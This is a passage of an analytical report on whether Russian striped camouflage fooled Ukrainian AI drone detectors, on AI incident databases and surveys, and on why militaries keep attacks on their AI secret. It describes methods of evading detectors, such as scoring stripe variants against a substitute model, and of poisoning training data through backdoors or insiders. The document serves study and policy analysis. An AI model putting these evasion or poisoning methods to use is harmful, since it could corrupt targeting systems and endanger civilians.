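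De Cubber predicted that the stripes would affect the detector if the drone's database did not include them. Neither he nor Humphreys claimed to have tested the Hornet's software, and only Perennial Autonomy and its partners know what data it was trained on. Humphreys's own laboratory, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, left out De Cubber's condition when it summarised the RFE/RL article in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). The summary states that experts "confirm" that zebra patterns can throw optical systems off. As with Moore's remarks about tyres, the retelling presented a reasonable statement about what could happen as a confirmation.

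De Cubber also pointed out that a military detector has to be narrow. One trained to find military buses should not report school buses. Civilian and military vehicles share the roads that Hornets patrol, so this restriction protects civilians. It may also make the detector easier to fool, because a model that reports only vehicles very similar to its training examples will miss more disguised ones. But Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, told France 24 that a model trained too hard on stripes may start to flag a logo on a civilian van.

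The stripes could be less effective at a distance. In RAND's desert trial, printed patches lost their effect when the camera was too far away to resolve them. No one has published the resolution of the Hornet's cameras, but suppose that one records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view. At 400 metres its view would be about 460 metres wide, so each pixel would cover 24 centimetres. A truck 8 metres long would then be about 33 pixels long, and a stripe 30 centimetres wide would cover little more than one pixel. The detector would receive something close to a truck-shaped grey smudge. At 200 metres the stripes would be clear, but the drone would have only six or seven seconds before it passed the truck. A narrower lens would resolve the stripes from farther away.

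Thermal cameras are the most common reason for doubting the paint. Marijan told France 24 that it would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on heat, and UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* relayed the same objection from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare specialist at the British institute RUSI, was more careful, saying the outcome would depend on how a drone combines its sensors and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

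This objection is sound for drones with thermal cameras, but the Hornet may not usually have one. Shumlianskyi's account mentions only Russian reports, from early spring 2026, of an experimental thermal camera on the drone. Hornets have attacked at dusk, which he took as a possible sign of cameras adapted to low light. If the standard model still depends on visible light, the paint makes most sense against the drone that the Russians supposedly had in mind.

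### Denials, doubts and what the speakers could know

On 3 June 2026, within about a week of the first photographs, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, commander of Ukraine's 422nd Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment, said on Army TV that the striped paint would not prevent his side "in any way" from burning the trucks. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026).

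Kolesnyk is in a better position to know than any of the academics. A drone regiment has video of its attacks, and its pilots would probably notice if their software kept missing trucks that they could see. But he gave no figures, and his published remarks do not say which drones or software his regiment uses. He was also making a prediction about paint that his pilots had had only days to encounter. And he was answering a question about outcomes, so his answer would be correct if a pilot spotted a striped truck by eye and destroyed it, even if the detector missed it completely.

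His denial is hard to use as evidence because he could be expected to make it whether or not the stripes worked. If they were hiding one truck in three from Ukrainian software, he would have had even more reason to deny it, because an admission would encourage Russia to paint the rest.

The same day, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal said in a headline that the camouflage helps Ukrainian drones. In the article, Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert and defence company executive, discussed the camouflage. Newdick explained that it could help drones because nothing else on the battlefield looks like a striped truck, so a developer could train a drone to look for stripes and treat any vehicle that has them as hostile. The paint would then make the trucks easier to identify, but only after a software update and only until Russia changed the pattern.

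One of the Russian bloggers also thought the stripes were unlikely to affect the modern algorithms in attack drones, but added that only combat experience would show whether they did. His doubt carries some weight because a supporter of the Russian army has little to gain by belittling its new camouflage. But he had no evident access to Ukrainian software and did not report that any striped truck had been hit, so his scepticism, like Humphreys's confidence, is an opinion about technology.

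The Brave1 spokesperson was probably the best-informed person quoted, but he disclosed the least. He told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but he had "no comment on the specifics". An organisation that retrains its models every few weeks could truthfully say this even if the stripes had never caused a miss.

### From June to December 2026

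Other disguises followed almost at once. On 8 June the monitoring group Krymskyi Veter reported a military Ural truck in northern Crimea repainted and modified to look like a commercial dump truck, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones*. The driver wore civilian clothes, but the truck still had its military number plates. A week later the partisan group Atesh reported that Russian troops near Henichesk were repainting vehicles in large numbers in blue, white and red. Litnarovych (2026) described this in *Russian Forces Disguise Military Vehicles as Civilian Trucks Near Crimea Supply Routes* as an apparent attempt to hide the vehicles from reconnaissance and long-range strikes.

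In August, Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a Ukrainian centre that studies the occupation, wrote that the Russians had switched from blue to orange. 24 Kanal quoted his three possible explanations: autumn was coming, the blue paint had run out, or Russia was trying to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones. He said he did not know which was right.

A civilian disguise, such as blue paint, is even more ambiguous than stripes as evidence that someone was trying to fool a machine. Stripes could hardly work on a person, so they suggest that the intended target was a machine. A civilian disguise may fool a detector that has learned to ignore civilian lorries, but it may equally be aimed at a human operator who does not want to kill a civilian driver.

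The dump truck appeared about a week after the striped trucks, too soon for anyone to have learned much from losses, so the change is not good evidence that Russia dropped the stripes because they failed. Different units may have tried different ideas. No public evidence shows when or whether the Russians stopped painting stripes.

By early December 2026, neither side had published data on how many striped trucks drones had encountered, how many the drones' software had missed, or how many had survived compared with green trucks on the same roads. Neither Ukraine nor Perennial Autonomy had announced retraining a model on striped vehicles. Humphreys told RFE/RL that retraining would take thousands of images, after which Russia could change the paint and start the cycle again. Developers might need fewer new photographs if they digitally added stripes to existing ones, and Newdick noted that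 they can train such systems quickly in a digital environment. Either way, an update would normally reach the drones without public notice.

Ukraine may well have enough data to settle the matter privately. Rozouvan's source said that more than 10,000 Hornets were used in the three months to early September. As an illustration, if each of 10,000 drones passed one truck and one truck in a hundred was striped, Ukraine would have 100 encounters with striped trucks. If its software missed 20% of plain trucks, 100 encounters would usually be enough to detect a miss rate of about 33% for striped ones, but not one of 25%. The army would also need to know about the trucks its software had missed. Outsiders have only the drone total and clips of strikes, which over-represent trucks whose disguise failed.

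### Computed or guessed

An optimised attack needs a model to compute against. Russia has captured at least one Hornet, but without the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. If that is correct, and Russia did not recover the software from another wreck, it could not have carried out a white-box attack on the Hornet, though it could still have computed a pattern against a substitute model.

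The stripes look like guesswork, but a computer could also have produced them. People have associated such stripes with confusing an enemy since 1917, and a soldier could paint them by hand in an afternoon. An engineer could also define a pattern by its stripe width, angle and starting point, and generate 900 versions from 10 widths, 18 angles and 5 starting points. The engineer could then add each version digitally to photographs of a truck and keep the one that a substitute detector scored lowest. That pattern would be an optimised attack, but it would still look like simple stripes.

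Identical stripes on trucks from different units would probably mean that somebody had issued a template, although an officer could have sketched it. Two very different patterns appeared within days, which suggests experimentation rather than a single computed answer. The case for guesswork is stronger for the tyres. Crews covered only the fuselage on some Tu-95s and part of the wings on others, and they had to remove the tyres before every flight and put them back afterwards, so a carefully computed layout would not have lasted long.

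The public record shows no more than an apparent attempt for either measure. The table lists what the sources establish for each of the five facts.

| Fact | Tyres on bombers | Striped trucks |
|---|---|---|
| A model was in use | Not shown. A Ukrainian official described an image-matching missile to The War Zone, but it may not use machine learning | Shown for Hornets in general by Shumlianskyi and Rozouvan, not for any flight over a striped truck |
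| The enemy altered the input to fool it | Alteration shown by satellite images in The War Zone; purpose inferred | Alteration shown by photographs in Newdick; purpose likely, from Russian bloggers in Modern Ghana |
| The model erred | Not shown | Not shown |
| The alteration caused the error | Not shown. Moore spoke of vision models in general, in The War Zone | Not shown. Humphreys predicted an effect, in RFE/RL |
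| The error changed the outcome | Not shown | Not shown. Kolesnyk denied that the paint would save trucks, in UNITED24 Media |

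## What incident databases and surveys record

Several organisations keep public records of AI failures and attacks on AI systems, and researchers have surveyed people who build such systems about the attacks they have seen. These systems are mostly civilian, so people can discuss their failures more freely than an army can. But most of the records depend on press reports, so an attack that no journalist hears about is unlikely to appear in them.

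### How the records are built

The AI Incident Database belongs to a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes how journalists, users and researchers submit reports, which editors review by hand. Under the database's guide for editors, a report is evidence and an incident is the database's own account of an event, so ten articles about one crash make one incident. An incident must involve an alleged harm or near-harm. A harm that has not yet happened counts only as an "issue", according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The same paper gives totals of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents for March 2026.

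The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a much larger, mostly automated monitor, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could cause harm) and unrelated events. Another model writes the summary from three of the articles. The OECD does not verify the articles, and it says its entries probably cover only a subset of what happens.

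MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It includes case studies, and outsiders can propose new ones. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for their contributions. These include Microsoft, several banks and the security company CrowdStrike, but no armed force.

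| Record | Who adds entries | Main sources | Size in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors, from submissions | Press, some research papers | More than 1,500 |
| OECD monitor | Language models | News articles | More than 16,600 |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | MITRE, partly from outside proposals | Research papers, press | A few dozen |

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues compared nine incident collections in a 2026 update of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) and found that most rely on media articles instead of reports from the organisations affected. By contrast, American law requires the aviation industry to report its incidents, as the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* points out.

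### A drone strike as an AI incident

A military system can enter these records without any army reporting it. In May 2026 the OECD's monitor added an entry titled *Ukrainian AI Drones Disrupt Russian Military Logistics Near Mariupol*, about Hornets and other drones that had destroyed Russian vehicles. The entry was based on news coverage, including accounts of alarm among Russian military bloggers. Its AI-generated explanation classes the event as an incident because the drones disrupted enemy logistics, "a form of harm to critical infrastructure and communities".

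The event therefore counts as an incident because the drones worked. If a painted pattern had fooled a Hornet, the truck would have driven on and the drone would have damaged nothing. The OECD's definition includes indirect harm, so the entry could in principle cover people later killed by the truck's shells. But a journalist would first have to learn that a drone had missed the truck, and why. An attack that diverted a weapon onto an apartment block would cause obvious harm and make the news, but journalists would probably report it as a stray missile.

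The monitor also collects articles for only four days after an event. If a captured document revealed an attack six months later, the software would probably treat the news as a separate event.

### The search of 2022

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database for adversarial attacks in August 2022 for their paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Gradients are the calculations behind many optimised attacks, including RAND's attack on the small image classifier. Among more than 1,600 reports, the keyword "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. In a February 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said more firmly that they had found no evidence of real incidents stemming from adversarial examples. The search results don't contradict this, since a report can mention adversarial machine learning without describing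 a real attack.

Because the database offered so little, the researchers turned to a security company's logs, which led to the study of 100 possibly adversarial phishing pages that NIST cites. They drew the pages from 9,174 inputs that the company's detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. The pages they discarded were out of distribution for innocent reasons, such as a new logo. Of the 100, 25 changed the style of the impersonated company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 cropped the logo and 16 left the name out. Some pages combined several of these tricks.

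The sample would miss the most successful attacks, because it included only pages the detector was uncertain about and not those it confidently judged harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not rule out computed patterns in the pages they did examine. They wrote that one would have to ask the attacker to be completely certain. In their talk, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

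Criminals have good reasons not to bother with adversarial examples. At Facebook, a spammer who wants to post a forbidden image has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before a classifier judges the image. An image optimised to fool the classifier would help only with that last check, and a blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check was responsible. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that computing an adversarial example takes fewer resources than building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common.

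Skilled people can also fool detectors without computing what to change. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners considered attacking copies of the detectors, but making the copies would have taken too many queries. They relied instead on their knowledge of web pages and needed only 320 queries. Another entrant, working alone, finished in 12 days with 608. However, each query returned a score that showed entrants whether a change had helped. A truck crew that repaints its vehicle gets no score, so an army may have more reason to experiment on a substitute model in a laboratory.

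### The records in 2026

The AI Incident Database has grown considerably since 2022, but the entries on adversarial examples that a web search turns up still describe research. One, from IEEE Spectrum, is about altered street signs, and another, from Hackread, about a projector that confuses image recognition. A third, *Tesla Autopilot’s Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, covers a 2019 test by the Chinese company Tencent. Tesla questioned whether the attack was practical, and the database's editors have since downgraded the entry from an incident to an issue. A web search is less thorough than the keyword search of 2022 and could have missed a real attack.

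In a broader review, Piao and colleagues examined 320 incidents involving 47 AI companies, recorded up to the end of 2024. They likewise found that most concerned the content AI systems produced, not technical attacks on the systems.

The phishing pages seem to have become an entry in ATLAS. PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS material, lists an incident dated December 2022, the month the paper appeared, in which "adversarial examples were identified in the logs" of a commercial phishing detector. If this is the same case, ATLAS records it as involving adversarial examples, although the researchers who studied it thought the attackers had probably computed nothing. Someone who counted ATLAS entries without reading the paper could mistake this one for evidence of optimised attacks.

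Press reports can also give the wrong cause. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues checked 253 reported incidents involving AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what actions to take. They corrected 76 records and found 2 that the sources contradicted. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker.

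Wang and colleagues then rebuilt 96 incidents on their own computers and paired each with a copy that lacked only the supposed cause. Current agents made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the cause present and in at most 1% without it. The researchers could make this comparison because anyone can pay to use the language models, but nobody outside the companies and armies concerned can run one on the Hornet's detector.

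### What 139 practitioners had seen

A survey can uncover attacks that never reached the press. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) put 32 questions to 139 people who worked with machine learning. They recruited respondents through their own contacts and online communities, did not pay them, and kept the answers anonymous. The largest groups worked in healthcare and IT security. Asked whether they had ever encountered a circumvention of an AI-based system, 24 respondents (17.3%) said yes, but the incidents they described were much less dramatic than a reader might expect from that figure.

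| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Data poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, only five replies, 3.6% of the sample, described adversarial attacks. Two of the three evasion cases involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors intentionally. In the third, people gamed a system for job applications. In the clearer of the two poisoning cases, workers who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them, and they stalled or sabotaged the work. None of the replies quoted in the paper mentions a computed pattern.

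Elsewhere in the survey, a respondent described something "kind of like a poisoning attack". Because of a badly configured filter, one family of malware had been so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. A respondent with less access to the system might have reported it as an attack.

The survey is too small and too dependent on volunteers to measure how common attacks are. It can include only attacks that respondents noticed, and fewer than a third claimed any knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One person declined to take part because of confidentiality. Grosse later led a collection of AI security incidents. It is the only one of the nine collections in Bieringer and colleagues' comparison that draws on anonymous reports, yet it contains just 32 incidents.

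### Eight supposed real-world attacks

Raff and colleagues examined eight attacks that others had presented as practical or real. Most came from the ATLAS case studies, and the rest from well-known research. For each, they asked whether an attacker would have had an easier way to reach the same goal, whether the attack would have achieved that goal, and whether ordinary security measures would have stopped it. They also noted which cases were academic experiments, lacked malice, or were weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the company concerned.

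Three of the eight were academic experiments, in which researchers copied a translation model, wore a patterned hat to defeat face recognition, and played a sound that fooled a voice-recognition system. In another three, outsiders found a weakness and the company learned of it. They got malicious files past the antivirus product Cylance, evaded a spam filter made by Proofpoint, and found that a face-recognition company had left its code and training data exposed. The exposed data could have enabled a white-box attack, but Raff and colleagues do not report that anyone carried one out.

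One of the two remaining cases was Google's 2011 accusation that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results, which Microsoft denied and which required no machine learning on either side. In the other, thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes, realistic computer-generated faces, to pass a face-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office, and fraudulently obtained $77 million. This was an adversarial attack in the broad sense, because the thieves used false faces to make the system accept the wrong people. Raff and colleagues do not say that anyone optimized the faces against the recognition model. A theft of that size also leaves missing money to investigate, even if nobody examines the model.

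None of the eight was an optimised attack that someone is known to have used maliciously. Raff and colleagues excluded attacks carried out by hand, but this would not have removed any optimised ones. They also excluded ATLAS cases for which they could find no other detailed account, and these could have included a real attack that its victim described only briefly.

The Cylance case is the most relevant to war. The researchers could take their time studying the product because the company sold it to home users. They found the list it used to recognise harmless programs and added text from that list to malicious files. An army that recovers a working drone with its software intact can study it in a similar way, and has no reason to tell the manufacturer what it finds.

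### Why organisations keep attacks to themselves

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports the conclusions of a July 2022 workshop on attacks against AI systems, held by CSET at Georgetown University and a Stanford programme on technology policy. The participants, who came from industry, universities, law and government, described several barriers to finding out how common such attacks are. Most of these barriers seem stronger in armed forces.

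Recognising an attack can take knowledge of machine learning that many security teams lack. A drone crew at the front is even less likely to have it, and the developers who have it may work for a company hundreds of kilometres away.

Organisations also have no standard way to track which models and data sets they use and what weaknesses these have. The problem is probably worse in an army that buys from many suppliers, as Ukraine's does, and keeps retraining its models.

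What counts as an attack is often unclear. The workshop's example was a person wearing sunglasses, which make face recognition harder, though most people wear them for the sun. In war, it is similarly unclear whether a camouflage net counts as an attack.

Participants from industry and government said they would benefit from exchanging information regularly but had no trusted forum for it. They expected the problem to stay mostly unnoticed until long after attackers had succeeded. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) describes a scheme, opened that year, in which organisations that submit incidents gain access to anonymised reports from others. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has since run two exercises on sharing such information, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The reports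 in MITRE's scheme go to members, so they may help defenders without adding anything to the public record.

This last barrier may be weaker inside an army than between companies. A general can order every drone unit to report suspicious misses, whereas a company cannot order its competitors to do so. But the army would have reason not to publish the reports, because the enemy could learn from them which patterns work.

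*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a count of 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 149 in 2023. It calls such figures severe underestimates, partly because disclosure is bad for companies' business and partly because laws require reports only above high thresholds. Legal reporting duties are increasing, however. Bieringer and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires some developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

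### From companies to armies

The preference for simple tricks probably extends to war. A truck crew can hide under trees, drive at night or hang up a net without knowing anything about neural networks, and these measures also work against human pilots. The tyres and stripes used in the war in Ukraine seem closer to the cropped logos on phishing pages than to laboratory attacks.

The rarity of optimised attacks is less likely to carry over to combat. A criminal stops at the cheapest method that makes money, and can move on to other victims if one company's detector is too good. An army cannot switch enemies in this way, and it has a research budget and can spread the cost of a pattern over many vehicles. If a pattern cost $1 million to design and the army painted it on 5,000 trucks, the design would cost $200 per truck. Participants in the 2022 workshop expected attacks to be most common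 where criminals could make money or where a state could gain a strategic advantage.

Berlin's point about varied attacks limits this saving. If all 5,000 trucks carried the same pattern, one update to the enemy's detector could defeat it. To avoid this, the army would have to pay for many different patterns, which might make smoke and netting cheaper again.

Civilian attacks are also easier to discover. The phishing detector kept records that researchers could inspect, and the tax fraud left false invoices. An attack drone usually destroys its records, and a truck that passes undetected leaves the enemy nothing to examine. Civilian records therefore reasonably indicate which methods attackers try first, but they reveal little about how often armies use optimised attacks.

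## Why both sides keep quiet, and how earlier secret countermeasures came to light

Companies that keep quiet about attacks on their AI are mostly protecting their business. An army also has to assume that the enemy reads everything it publishes. The information a statement would reveal depends on who makes it and whether the attack worked.

### Who would gain by speaking

An attacker whose pattern works could announce it to raise morale, impress allies and make enemy crews doubt their software. But the announcement would also prompt the enemy to retrain its detector at once, rather than after noticing the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern saves ten trucks a week, and that the enemy would need 20 weeks to notice it and two more to retrain. The pattern would save 220 trucks if the attacker stayed silent but only 20 if the attacker announced it on the first day, so the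 publicity would have to be worth more than 200 trucks.

The attacker has less to lose by disclosing an adversarial pattern once the enemy has retrained its model, though disclosure may still reveal how the attacker designs its patterns. The attacker also risks being wrong about whether the pattern worked.

An attacker whose pattern failed has even less reason to announce it. Admitting the failure would tell the enemy that its detector still works, and would embarrass whoever ordered the painting. But the attacker must warn its own drivers not to rely on the paint, and a warning sent to thousands of drivers may leak.

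A victim that admits its detector was fooled gives the attacker confirmation it usually cannot get on its own. The attacker could then paint the same pattern on all its trucks. Foreign customers might cancel orders, allies with the same detector might lose confidence in it, and drone crews might switch it off. The victim can still warn its other units and its allies privately. Officials have more reason to discuss a weakness in public when they want money or authority to fix it, as when Schuyler Moore cited the tyres on Russian bombers to argue for faster retraining.

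The target of a failed attack has the most to gain from disclosing it, because it can reassure its soldiers and customers and perhaps persuade the enemy to give up. But it may still stay quiet so that the enemy keeps using a method that doesn't work, such as painting trucks with stripes that the target's detector has learned to recognise.

A victim therefore has reason to say that an attack failed whether or not it did, which makes Major Kolesnyk's dismissal of the striped trucks hard to interpret. If commanders issued such denials after 90% of failed attacks and 75% of successful ones, a denial would multiply the odds of failure by only 1.2 (0.90 / 0.75). An observer who had thought failure 50% likely should then think it about 55% likely. An admission that an attack worked would normally be much stronger evidence, because it harms the person who makes it, but some people would benefit from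 having been attacked.

### Reasons to make a false claim

A manufacturer whose drone keeps missing trucks would rather blame the paint on the enemy's trucks than admit a flaw in its own training data. The buyer may be unable to check that explanation without the manufacturer's help.

A government whose drone has killed civilians could likewise claim that the enemy had corrupted the model. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, warns of this in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). If the United States secretly corrupted an enemy's AI and the AI then harmed civilians, he writes, the enemy might try to shift blame to the United States, especially if it had found signs of interference. The accusation might be partly true, and outsiders would then have to separate the effect of the poisoned data from that of a careless commander.

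Attackers can also gain from boasting. Conti argues that an enemy that distrusts its targeting software may return to slower human decisions. An attacker could get some of that benefit by falsely claiming to have poisoned the enemy's training data. To check the claim, the enemy would have to inspect perhaps millions of training images, and it might mistake ordinary labelling errors for sabotage. A false claim is also safer than a true one because it reveals no working method.

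An army that has suffered an adversarial attack can call it a technical fault, without revealing that the enemy's pattern works. People will readily believe this explanation, since detectors often fail when no one is attacking them.

### What the rules allow officials to disclose

Officials who want to speak may not be free to. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and it falls into one of eight categories. Several of these categories would cover an adversarial attack in combat, including those for military operations and weapons systems, covert action, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that matter to national security. Test results have no category of their own, but a test that shows which pattern defeats a detector describes a vulnerability.

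Officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that meets the standard for classification. For example, a table of missed trucks by paint pattern could be classified even though a single miss might not be.

Information usually stays classified for ten years, which officials can extend to 25. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years, so a record from 2026 would be declassified on 31 December 2051. But agencies can exempt information that would reveal current vulnerabilities or impair advanced technology in a weapon, normally for up to 50 years, or until 2076 for the same record. An army that retrains its detector every few weeks would struggle to argue that a particular weakness was still current after 25 years. It could more plausibly argue that the method behind the attack still worked.

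The order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. Outsiders can't easily enforce this rule, because a report that a tarpaulin defeats an expensive detector is embarrassing but also describes a real vulnerability. Agencies may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence or nonexistence is classified. A journalist who asks for reports of attacks on military AI could get this answer whether the agency holds hundreds of them or none.

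Basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security must stay unclassified. Universities can therefore keep publishing new attacks while armies say nothing about their experience. This helps explain why there are thousands of papers on these attacks but no confirmed use in combat.

No defence ministry or drone manufacturer appears to have publicly described a successful enemy attack on its own battlefield AI. Ukraine's Brave1 programme declined to give details about the striped trucks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already encountered poisoned models in its own systems. The article argues that governments spend too little on this threat, but its examples are civilian, even though a known military case would have strengthened the argument considerably.

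### The claim that the United States is poisoning enemy data

In 2025, Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* reported that the American military "is now deploying a covert AI sabotage tactic" to corrupt enemy systems before combat. If true, this would be the most important public case of data poisoning by an army, but the article names no official, unit, operation or target.

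It closely follows Conti's post, which the Lieber Institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point, published on 30 June 2025. Both texts describe enemy drones that misidentify American vehicles and logistics software that gives critical supplies too low a priority. They also compare poisoning to cryptographic sabotage in the Second World War and cite Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* on Chinese AI researchers. Both discuss Title 50, the part of American law that covers covert action, and the same three principles of the law of war. Inside Telecom does not name the post, so the connection is an inference, but so many shared details are very unlikely to be coincidental.

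Conti's post "argues for the strategic use of covert action" to poison enemy training data, but reports no operation. It explains how American law could permit such action, with a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. Conti thinks a compromised engineer inside the enemy's programme would be the most effective method, but also the hardest and riskiest. Other options are backdoors and small distortions that build up gradually. He is fairly cautious about the results, and writes that corrupted data "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification".

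Conti describes how secret agents might insert poisoned data through foreign laboratories or contractors, then writes, "This is not hypothetical." His evidence is that over 90% of Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay there. That may show an opportunity to recruit people, but it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned any data.

Conti was a graduate student at the Army's legal school, and the post carries a notice that the views are his own. If he had known of a secret programme, he could not lawfully have described it there. The United States may or may not be poisoning enemy data, but the press report adds no evidence that it is, because it presented Conti's proposal as existing practice.

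### Foil strips over Hamburg

Earlier armies kept countermeasures secret for similar reasons, and some of those secrets eventually came out. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany independently discovered that aircraft could confuse radar by dropping strips of metal foil, which the British called Window and the Germans called Düppel. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, each side held back from using the strips for fear the other would copy the idea.

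A strip reflects radar strongly if it is about half as long as the radar's wavelength. The German Würzburg radars, which directed guns, searchlights and fighters, used a wavelength of 53.5 centimetres, and the Lichtenstein radars on German night fighters used 61 centimetres. The RAF officer Rob O’Dell explains in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that strips of about 27 centimetres would disturb both types of radar.

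Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, saw the results of German experiments in 1942. According to O'Dell, he was so horrified that he banned further experiments, even on countermeasures, in case the secret reached Britain. But a wartime document summarised on the web page *Düppel considerations* lists a call for immediate countermeasures in October 1942, an order to begin work on them in December, and a test report in January 1943. If the document is accurate, the ban was incomplete or did not last. However, a handwritten note dates the document to about December 1943, when German officials may have wanted to show that they had acted in time.

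Britain used Window only after finding ways to limit its effect on British radars. In May 1943 a German crew defected to Scotland with a night fighter, and an examination confirmed that its radar was vulnerable to Window. Churchill authorised the use of Window from July. On the night of 24 to 25 July, 746 bombers bound for Hamburg dropped 92 million strips, which produced echoes like those of about 11,000 aircraft. The RAF lost 1.5% of its bombers, compared with 7.2% in a raid on the same city in similar weather a year earlier.

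The RAF could tell immediately that Window had worked. It had suspended its jamming of German radio for the night so that its listeners could hear the German controllers, who sounded panicked and bewildered. An army that hides a truck from a detector is unlikely to get this kind of confirmation, because a drone crew that doesn't know it missed a truck has nothing to report over the radio.

Window also showed how quickly an enemy can adapt. In the next three raids on Hamburg, all within ten days, losses rose to 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1%. On 17 August, German fighters using new tactics inflicted 7% losses during a raid on the weapons site at Peenemünde.

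The Germans knew about Window from the first night it was used, but the public learned of it later. In August 1945, the *Heinl radio business letter* (1945), an American trade newsletter, reprinted a *New York Times* story about the surprise at Hamburg. Germany's own restraint was harder to document, because the only evidence of an unused device is records and memories. The German document on Düppel, which had belonged to the radar historian Fritz Trenkle, turned up in an archive in December 2010 when someone was looking for a different file.

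The fear of imitation is probably weaker for patterns designed to fool AI. Foil cut to the right length disturbs any radar of the matching wavelength, whoever owns it, whereas a pattern optimised against one model may do little to another. An army that reveals a pattern would not necessarily give the enemy a usable weapon, but it would still show the enemy that the method works and help it retrain its models.

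### Code that outlasted its secrecy

Stuxnet was a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It altered the code in the industrial controllers that ran the machinery and hid the changes. According to the security company Symantec, an engineer inspecting an infected controller would have seen nothing wrong. Without a copy of the worm, investigators could have mistaken the damage for an ordinary equipment fault.

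Outsiders got copies of Stuxnet and discovered it because it spread too widely, according to Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014). In the article's account, the attackers first infected five Iranian organisations with links to the nuclear programme. Errors and design flaws then let the worm spread from one of them, a company called Behpajooh, to many computers inside and outside Iran. This account corrects an earlier story that the worm had escaped from the Natanz plant.

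The security company VirusBlokAda reported the worm on 17 June 2010. By late September it had infected about 100,000 computers, around 60% of them in Iran. Each copy recorded which computers it had passed through and when. Symantec collected 3,280 samples and traced about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones, the earliest from June 2009. The attackers had probably completed their initial attack before anyone discovered the worm.

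A more cautiously designed version of Stuxnet stayed secret for longer. It was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through project files for the Siemens software used to program the controllers. Symantec later found a copy and revealed it in February 2013, more than five years after it began circulating.

A program called fast16 is a closer parallel to data poisoning. According to The Hacker News (2026), researchers at the company SentinelOne found that fast16 altered engineering and simulation software as it loaded, so that the software made small but systematic errors. It was also designed to spread the same errors across a whole facility, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's computer could have got the same wrong answer. Similarly, an army that installs one poisoned model on a thousand drones cannot find the fault by comparing the drones.

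The fast16 files date from 2005. Somebody uploaded one of them to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, in October 2016. Soon afterwards, hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers leaked material allegedly stolen from a group suspected of ties to America's National Security Agency, and one of the leaked files contained the name "fast16". SentinelOne published the connection between the uploaded file and the leak in April 2026. For almost ten years, nobody had publicly recognised the uploaded file, although it was in a collection that security researchers use.

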